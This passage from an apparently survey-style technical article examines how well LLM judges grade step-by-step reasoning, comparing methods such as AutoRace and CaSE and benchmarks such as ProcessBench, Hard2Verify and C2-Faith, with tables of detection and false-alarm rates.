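| Llama-2-70B | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The StrategyQA results are the strangest. Across all nine models, answer accuracy ranged only from 0.63 to 0.79, while AutoRace scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.91. Qwen-1.5 7B had the most right answers but a low AutoRace score, and the two models with the highest AutoRace scores were among the three with the fewest right answers.

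GPT-4 turbo's AutoRace score is 26 points higher than its answer accuracy, so AutoRace must have passed at least 26% of GPT-4 turbo's chains even though their answers were wrong according to the key. When AutoRace builds its list of criteria, it treats a wrong answer as proof of a mistake, so by that standard it missed an error in each of these chains.

Hao and colleagues mostly blame the dataset. They found many StrategyQA questions ambiguous or oversimplified, and report that the reasoning from GPT-4, Claude-3 and Gemini was more careful than the other models' and sometimes more careful than the reference solutions. If so, the low answer accuracy understates how well the better models reason, and AutoRace derived its StrategyQA criteria partly from unreliable references.

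The other possibility is that GPT-4 gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own. GPT-4 wrote the criteria and applied them, and a closely related model came first. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that the criteria LLMs write are consistent within one model but differ considerably between models. Another company's model might have written different criteria and ranked the models differently.

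GPT-4 may favor reasoning similar to its own when it grades, but that can't fully explain GPT-4 turbo's results. GPT-4 turbo also did well on tasks checked by a program, with the best score on Blocksworld and the second best on PrOntoQA. On GSM8K, GPT-4 gave the highest score to a competitor's model, Claude-3 Opus. These results make it plausible that GPT-4 turbo and Claude-3 Opus reasoned better than the smaller models.

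They are much weaker evidence about the 13-point gap between the two on StrategyQA, where their answer accuracy was nearly the same and no program checked the reasoning. The human-labelled chains used to test AutoRace don't explain the gap either, since they came from older or weaker models such as GPT-3, PaLM 2 and Llama-2-70B. A better test would have people read the GPT-4 turbo chains that AutoRace passed despite their "wrong" answers, without knowing which model wrote them. If most of those chains were sound, the answer key would be at fault.

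## Does a judge grade better when it cannot see later steps?

AutoRace gives GPT-4 a whole reasoning chain and asks for one verdict. CaSE (causal stepwise evaluation), which Do and colleagues described in October 2025, also prompts a general LLM, but it asks about one quality of one step at a time and hides everything after that step. "Causal" here means only that later text can't influence a verdict, just as a language model's next word depends only on the words before it.

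For a question Q, the verdict on step k is

Eval_a(step k | Q, step 1, …, step k − 1)

where the quality a is relevance or coherence. A chain passes on a quality only if every step does.

CaSE hides later steps when it scores a step's relevance and coherence, and Do and colleagues argue that this restriction itself makes the verdicts better. ReasonEval and two of the prompts that Tyen and colleagues tested in 2023 had already scored each step without the later ones.

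The table shows what each kind of judge would know when it grades Llama's faulty chain about Henry's bike trip.

| Step | What a CaSE judge has read before it | What a whole-chain judge also knows | Reasonable verdict under CaSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 20 + 15 = 35 miles between the stops | The question | Steps 2 and 3 | Relevant; no earlier step to conflict with |
| 2. 60 − 35 = 25 miles without stopping | The question and step 1 | Step 3 | Relevant; coherence arguable |
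| 3. The answer is 25 | The question and steps 1 and 2 | Nothing more | Incoherent, because step 1 gave 35 |

A whole-chain judge sees that step 2 subtracts the 35 miles from the trip and that the chain ends at 25, the right answer. It might therefore treat step 1 as a badly worded reference to the distance outside the stops. A CaSE judge sees only the question and the false claim when it grades step 1, so it has less evidence for that reading. At step 3, both judges have the same text, so hiding later steps can change only the verdicts on steps 1 and 2.

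The example also shows a gap in CaSE. Steps 1 and 2 could both pass for relevance and coherence, because the mistake in step 1 is one of correctness. Step 3 contradicts step 1, but CaSE may never grade step 3, because Do and colleagues define the chain as the steps before the final answer. They also test their judges on correctness, and a check for correctness should catch Henry's 35 miles.

### The argument from hindsight

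Do and colleagues argue that a judge who knows how a chain continues may find it more coherent than it is, or miss an early flaw because the later steps seem to work. They also point out that grading step by step matches the way LLMs write. This argument is weaker, since an examiner doesn't have to read a proof the way the student wrote it.

There is good evidence that later steps influence a judge. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that search a code repository for the files relevant to a reported problem. The same LLM judge, with the same instructions, picked the step most to blame for the outcome with later steps hidden and with them visible. When they were visible, its choice moved later in 59 of 70 cases, stayed the same in 10 and moved earlier in one. The average shift was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the start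 of the run and 1 is the end. Two other judge models showed shifts of 0.43 and 0.39 on a smaller set of cases.

This fits the idea that hindsight draws attention away from early steps. But it doesn't show that the judge was wrong to change its choice, because later steps can also contain real evidence. To find out which steps mattered, He and colleagues replaced individual steps and reran the rest. None of the 190 effects they measured was statistically reliable after they corrected for the number of tests. Picking the most important step is also a different task from marking each step right or wrong.

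### What the experts labelled

To test CaSE, Do and colleagues built two datasets, MRa-GSM8K and MRa-MATH. Each has 100 solutions, half of which contain a wrong step, taken from an older dataset that already had correctness labels. The solutions came from language models built for math, such as MetaMath, Abel and WizardMath.

Do and colleagues hired six experts in mathematics education, three for each dataset, to label whether each step was relevant and whether it was coherent. Afterwards, five of the six said that judging these qualities separately from correctness gave useful insight into the reasoning, and the sixth was neutral.

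Among the flawed solutions in MRa-GSM8K, 52% of those that were relevant and coherent throughout reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the others. The same comparison isn't possible in MRa-MATH because all its solutions reach the right answer.

Do and colleagues describe relevance and coherence as drivers of successful reasoning, but these figures show only a correlation. A model is more likely to stay on track and to recover from a slip when the problem is easy, and a stronger model would probably do better at both. The size of the difference is also uncertain because the comparison covers only about 50 flawed solutions. If the two groups were equal in size, the figures would be 13 of 25 and 6 of 25, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 54 percentage points.

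An expert who sees that a solution ends correctly may be more willing to call its steps relevant. Do and colleagues don't mention hiding later steps from the experts, so the human labels may contain some of the hindsight that CaSE is meant to avoid.

### How much better are the verdicts?

Do and colleagues compared CaSE with judges that could see the whole chain. They call this baseline "Best-of-N" with N = 8, although the name usually refers to picking the best of several answers. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over relevance, coherence and correctness.

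| Judge | MRa-GSM8K: whole chain | MRa-GSM8K: CaSE | MRa-MATH: whole chain | MRa-MATH: CaSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.480 | 0.612 | 0.442 | 0.644 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.606 | 0.660 | 0.649 | 0.669 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.559 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.715 | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.715 | 0.759 | 0.709 | 0.737 |
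| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.766 | 0.732 | 0.742 |

CaSE does better in 12 of the 14 comparisons, but the improvement is large only for the weakest judge, Phi-3.5-mini. For GPT-4o, the improvement is 0.020 on one dataset and 0.010 on the other, and both 32-billion-parameter models do slightly worse with CaSE on MRa-MATH. With 100 solutions per dataset, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

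Do and colleagues suggest that later steps mislead small models more easily. Alternatively, a small model may find it hard to keep track of many steps at once, and CaSE may simply give it an easier task.

Most of the improvement from CaSE is in correctness. Averaged over the seven judges, macro-F1 for correctness rises by 0.10 on MRa-GSM8K and 0.08 on MRa-MATH, while relevance and coherence, the two qualities CaSE was designed to measure, each rise by about 0.03. For the four largest judges on MRa-MATH, the average gains in relevance and coherence are below 0.005.

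Even the improvement in correctness is doubtful, because the published figures for the two methods don't seem to come from the same labels. For correctness on MRa-MATH, Qwen3-32B has an accuracy of 0.959 and a macro-F1 of 0.806 with CaSE. If both measures are calculated over all the steps together, as is usual, at most 8% of the steps can be wrong. But the whole-chain judge's accuracy of 0.840 and macro-F1 of 0.823 are possible only if at least 26% are wrong.

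Perhaps one calculation counted only the first error in each solution as wrong, while the other also counted every step after it. Whatever the reason, some of the apparent improvement may come from a difference in scoring. GPT-4o's correctness figures on MRa-GSM8K don't have this problem, and they show macro-F1 rising from 0.745 to 0.788.

### Is hiding the later steps what helps?

Unlike the whole-chain baseline, CaSE both hides later steps and grades each step separately. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested separate grading without hiding later steps. Their method, ParaStepVerifier, uses a separate request for each step. The judge sees the later steps as context but is told to decide only whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps.

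They tested it on solutions to olympiad-style problems. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the F1 score for identifying flawed solutions rose from 75.9 to 83.4 out of 100. Experts found about 60% of the solutions to problems with a final answer flawed, so a grader that rejected everything would score about 75 on those problems, which makes the starting score less impressive than it looks. Still, the improvement shows that grading steps separately can help even when the judge sees the whole chain.

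A judge's instructions also affect how well it grades. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the records of a simulated customer-support agent. Some faults, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, left the final reply to the customer unchanged. For these faults, Mohammadi took the rate at which a judge flagged the faulty records and subtracted the rate at which it flagged the same records without the fault. The difference was 0.69 when the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply. It was 1.00 when the same model was told to check each step, meaning it flagged every faulty record and none of the clean ones.

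These results make it plausible that much of CaSE's benefit comes from making the judge focus on one step. To separate this from the effect of hiding later steps, a test would have to keep the separate requests and the instructions the same and change only whether the judge sees later steps. Do and colleagues don't report such a test.

Step-by-step grading also raises more false alarms. In the 2023 tests by Tyen and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 39.8% of chains when it read them whole. This rose to 52.9% when it graded one step at a time without seeing the later ones. But most of those chains contained a mistake. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to chains with and without mistakes, can be calculated for the same two prompts from Hao and colleagues' results. By that measure, the false alarms outweighed the extra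 mistakes found.

In one test of step-by-step judging, Mittal and Arike (2026) found in *C2-Faith* that o4-mini wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct steps. If these errors were independent, a judge with that error rate would reject about three in four fully correct 13-step chains. The step-level scores in Do and colleagues' table don't show this effect, but it will affect anyone who uses CaSE to accept or reject whole solutions.

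### Better prompts and better training data

Do and colleagues also used relevance and coherence to improve reasoning models. In one experiment, they defined both qualities in the prompts of QwQ-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and told the models to satisfy them at every step. Accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Each competition has 30 problems and each model attempted every problem three times, so this is about four more right answers in 360 attempts.

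CaSE mostly gave the new solutions better scores as well. For the DeepSeek model on AIME 2024, the share of solutions that were relevant throughout rose from 60.0% to 76.7%. However, the model's prompt had included the judge's criteria, so this is weak evidence of better reasoning. QwQ-32B's scores on AIME 2025 fell slightly for both qualities.

Filtering training data had a larger effect. Do and colleagues started with 159,000 solutions from a Gemini model. They used CaSE to select 1,000 in which every step was relevant and coherent, and trained models of three sizes on them. For comparison, they trained the same models on s1K, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had chosen from the same collection for difficulty, diversity and quality. The table gives the percentage of solutions that met each standard.

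| Model size | Training data | Right answer | Coherent throughout | Relevant throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | s1K | 16.7 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| 4 billion | Selected by CaSE | 18.9 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| 8 billion | s1K | 18.9 | 40.0 | 47.8 |
| 8 billion | Selected by CaSE | 24.4 | 41.1 | 45.6 |
| 32 billion | s1K | 30.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 32 billion | Selected by CaSE | 36.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 |

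The evaluation in the last two columns is circular, as in Xia and colleagues' filtering experiment, because CaSE both selected the training data and scored the models trained on it. A bias in the judge unrelated to good reasoning could therefore improve the scores in both columns.

The accuracy column is a partial answer to this objection because it depends only on the final answers. All three models got more answers right after training on the CaSE selection. The percentages are consistent with three attempts at a 30-problem competition, in which case the gains would be two, five and six more right answers out of 90. These gains are small, but the CaSE selection also did better than s1K and a random selection on two other question sets, MATH and GPQA.

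Even so, the accuracy gains don't show that hiding later steps helped, because Do and colleagues didn't compare their selection with one made by a judge that saw the whole chain. Requiring every step to pass also favours short solutions, which have fewer chances to fail, so length may explain some of the gains.

### When later steps are evidence

Later steps can help a grader find errors, even though the hindsight argument treats them as a source of bias. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a backward reading to trained process reward models. The forward reading scores a step from the question and the steps before it, while the backward reading uses the question and the steps after it, in reverse order. A small network then sets the weight of each score.

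On ProcessBench, adding a backward reading raised the average F1 score for finding the first error from 24.6 to 30.2. The scores are still low, but they rose in all 12 comparisons. In a separate test of choosing among candidate solutions, combining two forward readers worked less well than combining a forward and a backward reader, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. Later steps helped most near the start of a solution, which is where CaSE hides the most text.

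In one example, the task is to find a formula for the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15, in which each term is twice the previous one plus 1. Step 2 proposes 2*n* − 1, when the right formula is 2 to the power *n*, minus 1. The forward reader gave this step a perfect score of 1.00, while the backward reader gave it 0.29. A careful judge wouldn't need the later steps to catch the error, because the proposed formula gives 5 for the third term, which step 1 calculated as 7. The backward reading made up for a weakness in this scorer that a stronger judge might not have.

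Unlike coherence, relevance may not be possible to judge from the earlier steps alone, which is also a problem for ReasonEval's redundancy score. Suppose a correct solution to Henry's problem begins, "The two end stretches add up to 20 + 15 = 35 miles." This step is useful if the next one subtracts 35 from 60, but it contributes nothing if the solution then starts again and finds the answer as 45 − 20. A CaSE judge has to grade the step without seeing which happens. It could reasonably pass any step that might help, but its grade would then measure whether the step was sensible to try rather than whether the solution needed it. Grading coherence from the earlier steps and relevance from the finished chain would avoid this problem.

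### Mistakes that the model corrects

CaSE has the same problem as ReasonEval when a chain gives the distance between Henry's stops as 35 miles and then corrects it. A judge that checks correctness should fail the incorrect step even though the chain later corrects it, and the whole chain then fails.

With CaSE, the correction may also lose marks for coherence, because it contradicts the step before it. A sensible judge would probably pass it, but a judge that applied the definition strictly would not. Yang and colleagues' labelling rules avoid this by counting a sound correction as correct. A CaSE judge could follow these rules, because they require only the earlier steps.

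Reading ahead can make the judge stricter about a step that the model later withdraws. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* describes a prompt that gives the judge the later steps and tells it to look for corrections in them. If the model later fixes a flaw in the current step, the judge has to mark that step as incorrect, even if the final answer is right. This prompt uses the later steps to expose an early mistake, the opposite of the effect that Do and colleagues worry about. A judge that sees the whole chain might excuse Henry's 35 miles if no later step mentions them, but it would be less likely to miss the error after the model has pointed it out.

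The two datasets can't show how well CaSE handles chains that correct their own mistakes, because their solutions come from older math models that rarely do this. When filtering training data, requiring every step to pass will also tend to remove solutions with corrected mistakes. The loss may be small if the aim is to teach self-correction, since *First Try Matters* found that training on solutions with more reflection improved accuracy by making the first attempt better rather than by teaching models to fix their mistakes. The accuracy gain is still a reason to keep some of these solutions.

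An apparent correction does not always remove the error. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes true corrections from fake ones and finds that Qwen3-8B cleared only a very small part of its errors through reflection. A judge that reads ahead therefore has to check a claimed correction as carefully as any other step before excusing the mistake.

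## How often do LLM judges miss a bad step?

To measure how often a judge misses errors, researchers need chains in which they already know where the errors are. The errors can be natural, meaning that a model made them on its own, or planted by researchers. Besides missed errors and false alarms, *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a third kind of failure, in which the judge rejects a faulty chain but blames the wrong step. A judge would fail this way if it flagged the answer of 25 as the error in Llama's chain about Henry's bike trip.

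### The first tests

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues reported that language models could not reliably find mistakes in reasoning, even in simple tasks such as sorting words. GPT-4 graded only about half of the chains correctly, even when it checked one step at a time. However, the models could correct a mistake when told where it was. REVEAL followed in 2024 with factual questions, and the next two collections covered mathematics.

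ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, contains 3,400 solutions with natural errors. The judge has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. It gets credit for a faulty solution only if it identifies that exact step, so the scores below don't separate missed errors from wrongly located ones. All figures are percentages.

| Problems | GPT-4o: first error located | GPT-4o: sound solutions passed | o1-mini: first error located | o1-mini: sound solutions passed |
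|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.0 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 97.9 |
| MATH | 54.4 | 76.6 | 83.5 | 95.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8 | 58.4 | 80.2 | 95.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 45.2 | 65.6 | 74.8 | 91.7 |

On the olympiad problems, GPT-4o failed to locate more than half of the errors and also rejected over a third of the sound solutions, so leniency alone doesn't explain its mistakes. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did far better at both tasks. The scores may be slightly too high, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, and those were probably the hardest to judge. Most were discarded because no three out of up to five experts agreed on a label.

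PRMBench, from January 2025, uses planted errors. It has 6,216 problems, and the average solution has 13.4 steps, 2.1 of them faulty. Song and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 caught 49.8% of the faulty steps and passed 89.0% of the correct ones, making it more lenient than GPT-4o. The Gemini model scored 68.8 on the benchmark's combined measure, compared with 83.8 for human graders. Including worked examples of grading in the prompt made little difference.

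### Harder proofs and newer judges

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs by stronger models. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Fifty-two annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on a result without proper justification, or built on an earlier wrong step. By these strict rules, 42% of the steps were wrong.

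| Judge | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Faulty solutions rejected | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 93.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 78.6 | 90.5 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 97.5 | 52.3 | 70.3 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 58.9 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 12.0 |

The weaker judges failed mainly by passing almost every solution. GPT-5 rejected nearly all the faulty solutions, but it found the first error in fewer than two thirds of them. It also rejected 6 of the 42 solutions that had no errors.

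Part of the gap between detecting an error and locating it comes from how the judge is prompted. For the last column, the prompt asked only for the number of the first wrong step. When Pandit and colleagues instead had the judge label every step and took the first one it marked wrong, GPT-5's combined score for this task (the harmonic mean of its success rates on faulty and sound solutions) rose from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini's rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Some weaker judges scored lower with this method.

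Letting a judge reason longer also helped. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 on the step labels at low reasoning effort and 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over several quick runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement.

A stricter way to combine runs is to mark a step as wrong if any run flags it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, did this with up to eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini and caught around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 78.7% from a single run, because each extra run can add false alarms but never remove them.

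The same model, GPT-5.4 mini, did much worse on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected 109 errors from 100 papers whose authors had later disclosed them. After eight runs, the model still missed roughly 40% of these errors. They also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had reported 24 errors. In one run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of them, and 76% of its objections matched something a referee had reported.

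Barkallah and colleagues' method did better on the 16 proofs. An LLM first rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and the judge then checks the modules one at a time. The judge found 66% of the errors this way, and 77% of its objections matched the list of known errors. The set is so small that the improvement amounts to about three more errors. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched it, so its mistakes could have affected the scores.

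In *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026), the most recent broad comparison of leading models, Kong, Wu and colleagues had experts label 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate and doctoral exams. They scored each judge's verdict, then checked whether its explanation and the location it gave for the error matched the experts'.

| Judge | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
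|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

The judges missed between 27% and 62% of the invalid proofs, and the best two identified the actual fault in only a little over half. The miss rate should be lower on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs that are hard to judge. They had another model check each proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. Stronger models have also come out since.

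GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of these cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation, as a real error. Of the 112 invalid proofs it passed, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and 25 had a structural fault, such as an incomplete argument.

### One altered step

C2-Faith, which Mittal and Arike released in March 2026, offers more control because the rest of each chain is known to be good. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K, with a median of 13 steps, in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. An LLM then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that the step no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19*x*" to "subtract 19*x*". The other steps stayed the same.

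Three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, did two tasks with these solutions. In one, they saw a single step and everything before it, and said whether the step followed. In the other, they read the whole chain and named the first step that didn't follow, if there was one. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Result (%) | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
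|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: altered steps caught | 82.7 | 94.7 | 92.0 |
| Single step: sound steps flagged | 11.4 | 29.6 | 10.4 |
| Whole chain: altered chains flagged | 89.3 | 88.4 | 94.2 |
| Whole chain: altered step located | 57.6 | 55.8 | 68.0 |
| Whole chain: sound chains flagged | 54.9 | 49.3 | 40.4 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps but also flagged nearly 30% of the sound ones. The o4-mini model had almost as high a catch rate and only about a third as many false alarms.

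When reading whole chains, all three judges flagged altered chains far more often than they identified the bad step. Some of the wrong choices were close. In the altered chains that a judge flagged, it named a step within two steps of the right one 76% to 81% of the time. Other wrong choices may have been false alarms that happened to fall in altered chains, since the judges also flagged 40% to 55% of the sound chains. The judges tended to name too early a step, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stop at the first suspicious step, which would be consistent with false alarms.

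All three judges caught 79.8% of the altered steps in the single-step task. Their misses overlapped so little that, according to Mittal and Arike, combining several judges could raise detection above 98%. But if one flag were enough to reject a step, at least 29.6% of sound steps would also be rejected, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone flags that many.

How often o4-mini caught an altered step also depended on the kind of alteration. It caught 93% to 95% of the alterations that swapped a number or an operator, but only 30 of the 37 (81%) in which the LLM had substantially reworded the step while keeping its topic. The steps it caught also contained more mathematical symbols on average than those it missed. A wrong sentence can still sound plausible, and it is harder to compare with the line above than a wrong symbol is.

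### Missing steps

Mittal and Arike also tested whether judges notice missing steps. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps from the same 450 solutions. In a 13-step solution, that is one, three, four or six of the eight middle steps. The judges then scored how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference scores in a separate run, with access to the original solution and the deleted steps.

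| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Every judge gave higher scores than the reference at every level. How much the judges overrate is uncertain, because the reference scores come from an LLM, and a grader that has seen the deleted steps may penalize their absence too heavily. People also disagree about which steps a writer can leave out. But even without the reference, the judges seem insensitive to missing steps. o4-mini's average score fell by less than one point when the number of missing steps rose from one to six.

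The judges were also poor at ranking the chains by completeness. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the heaviest cut, the rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. With 10% deleted, DeepSeek-V3.1's correlation was about zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, but o4-mini was the best at locating them.

### Does it help to tell the judge the answer?

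A judge that knows the correct answer can at least tell when a chain reaches the wrong one. In an April 2026 pilot study, Ling, Liu and colleagues (*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*) tested whether knowing the answer also helps a judge find the bad step. They gave four small models 600 PRMBench problems, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without.

| Judge | First error located, without the answer | First error located, with the answer |
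|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 66% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 61% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 59% |

The answer made almost no difference. Ling and colleagues compared the two conditions for each model on three groups of errors. Only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant (p = 0.012), and its effect was negligible. At least one p-value that low would turn up by chance in about one of every seven sets of 12 tests.

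This is plausible, because an answer gives little information about where a chain went wrong. Knowing that Henry rode 25 miles between his stops doesn't expose the error in Llama's first step, since the chain also ends at 25. It might even make the judge more likely to accept the chain. A worked solution contains more information, and it helped GPT-4o somewhat in the test by Srivatsa and colleagues.

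Ling and colleagues' result covers only small models and planted errors, and some of their measures are insensitive to change. The judges without the answer labelled between 70% and 82% of the steps correctly, but a grader that passed every step would get about 84%, because only about 16% of the steps in PRMBench are faulty. The figures for locating the first error are more informative, and they also show no improvement.

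### Planted and natural errors

Two of the judges in C2-Faith were also tested in Hard2Verify. GPT-4.1 flagged 89.3% of the chains with a planted error in C2-Faith, but only 20.3% of the solutions with natural errors in Hard2Verify. For o4-mini, the figures were 94.2% and 70.3%. Planting the errors can't explain the whole difference, because the Hard2Verify problems are much harder and the prompts were different. GPT-4.1 was also far less likely to flag work of any kind in Hard2Verify. It flagged only one of the 42 sound solutions there, compared with more than half of the sound chains in C2-Faith.

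Planted errors are still likely to be easier to find than natural ones. In a correct solution to Henry's problem, the second stop is at mile 60 − 15 = 45, the stops are 45 − 20 = 25 miles apart, and the answer is 25. A tester might change the second step to 45 + 20 = 65 and leave the final answer alone. The new distance is longer than the whole trip and contradicts the final answer. Llama's natural error is harder to notice because only the description of a number is wrong.

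Natural errors can also be omissions. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general. The judge, the open model Seed-OSS-36B, passed the step without mentioning the gap. An LLM that alters one line at a time is unlikely to produce many errors like this.

Planting errors can also make scores too low. If an alteration doesn't make the step wrong, a judge that rightly passes it is counted as missing an error. Song and colleagues had people check a tenth of PRMBench and found that just over 92% of the alterations were correct and reasonable. If the remaining 8% left the steps sound, even a perfect judge would appear to miss about 8% of the errors. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as faulty, and these are harder to recognise than wrong ones. This may partly explain why GPT-4o caught only 58.2% of the faulty steps in PRMBench,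 while the judges in C2-Faith caught 83% to 95%.

Tests with natural errors have their own biases. ProcessBench leaves out the cases on which experts disagreed, and AdvancedMathBench deliberately keeps the cases on which a model wavered. In the research papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected, the only labeled errors are those the papers' authors disclosed, so a genuine new error that a judge finds counts as a false alarm. A miss rate from any of these tests therefore describes how a judge performs on one kind of material, and anyone using the judge elsewhere should have people label a sample of the new chains.

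### How many of the warnings are false?

Even a judge with good scores can give mostly false warnings if wrong steps are rare. Suppose that 5% of steps are wrong, and that the judge catches 90% of the wrong steps and flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 steps:

- 50 are wrong, and the judge flags 0.90 × 50 = 45 of them.
- 950 are sound, and the judge flags 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 of them.

The judge flags 92.5 steps in all, and 47.5 of these, or 51%, are sound. In general, if *p* is the share of steps that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong steps that the judge catches and *f* the share of sound steps that it flags, then

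share of flagged steps that are sound = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table keeps the same judge and changes only how common wrong steps are.

| Steps that are wrong | Wrong steps flagged, per 1,000 steps | Sound steps flagged, per 1,000 steps | Flagged steps that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 42% (as in Hard2Verify) | 378 | 29 | 7% |

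With measured rates too, a larger share of a judge's warnings are false when fewer steps are wrong. GPT-5 caught 78.7% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify and flagged 5.6% of the correct ones. Only about 9% of its warnings were false, because so many steps in Hard2Verify are wrong. If only 5% of steps were wrong, the same two rates would make about 58% of its warnings false. For o4-mini, using its single-step rates from C2-Faith, about 68% would be false.

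Catching more errors would do little to reduce the share of warnings that are false. If the judge in the example caught all 50 wrong steps, 49% of its warnings would still be false. Halving its false alarms instead, from 5% to 2.5% of sound steps, would lower that share to 35%.

A pass from this judge is more informative than a warning. The judge passes 907.5 of the 1,000 steps, and only 5 of those are wrong, about one in 180. A person who checked just the 93 or so flagged steps would find 45 of the 50 errors, but a filter that automatically deleted every flagged step would remove slightly more sound steps than wrong ones.

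## What must be true of the grader for its scores to mean anything?

A judge's miss rate describes how it performed on one kind of material. Anyone who uses its scores on other material also relies on assumptions about the grader, and four matter most:

1. The grader understands the problem well enough to recognise a mistake.
2. It doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the model it grades.
3. It responds to the logic of a chain and not to its length, tone or polish.
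4. The written steps show what produced the answer.

The four methods don't depend on these assumptions equally.

| Assumption | ROSCOE | ReasonEval | AutoRace and CaSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Similarity takes its place | Needed from the base model | Needed from the LLM judge |
| Independent mistakes | Hardly needed, because the formulas don't work on the problem | Needed, especially if the base model is related to the model it grades | Needed, especially if the judge is related to the model it grades |
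| Logic over presentation | Needed, but similarity depends on wording | Needed | Needed |
| Steps that produced the answer | Needed only to explain the model's behaviour | Needed only to explain the model's behaviour | Needed only to explain the model's behaviour |

### Does the grader understand the problem?

SocREval shows most clearly that the grader must understand the problem, because GPT-4 has to solve it before grading the chain. If GPT-4 wrongly concludes that Henry's stops were 35 miles apart, it will probably reject a correct chain that ends at 25 and pass a wrong one that ends at 35. Hao and colleagues give a real example from multi-step arithmetic in which GPT-4's own solution contained the same mistake as the chain, so SocREval missed it.

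They also blame mistakes in GPT-4's own solutions for many of SocREval's rejections of sound chains. On the arithmetic set, SocREval passed 55% of the sound chains and AutoRace passed 85%. People rarely disagree about whether arithmetic is correct, so such mistakes are a plausible cause. The cutoff on SocREval's five-point scale may also have contributed.

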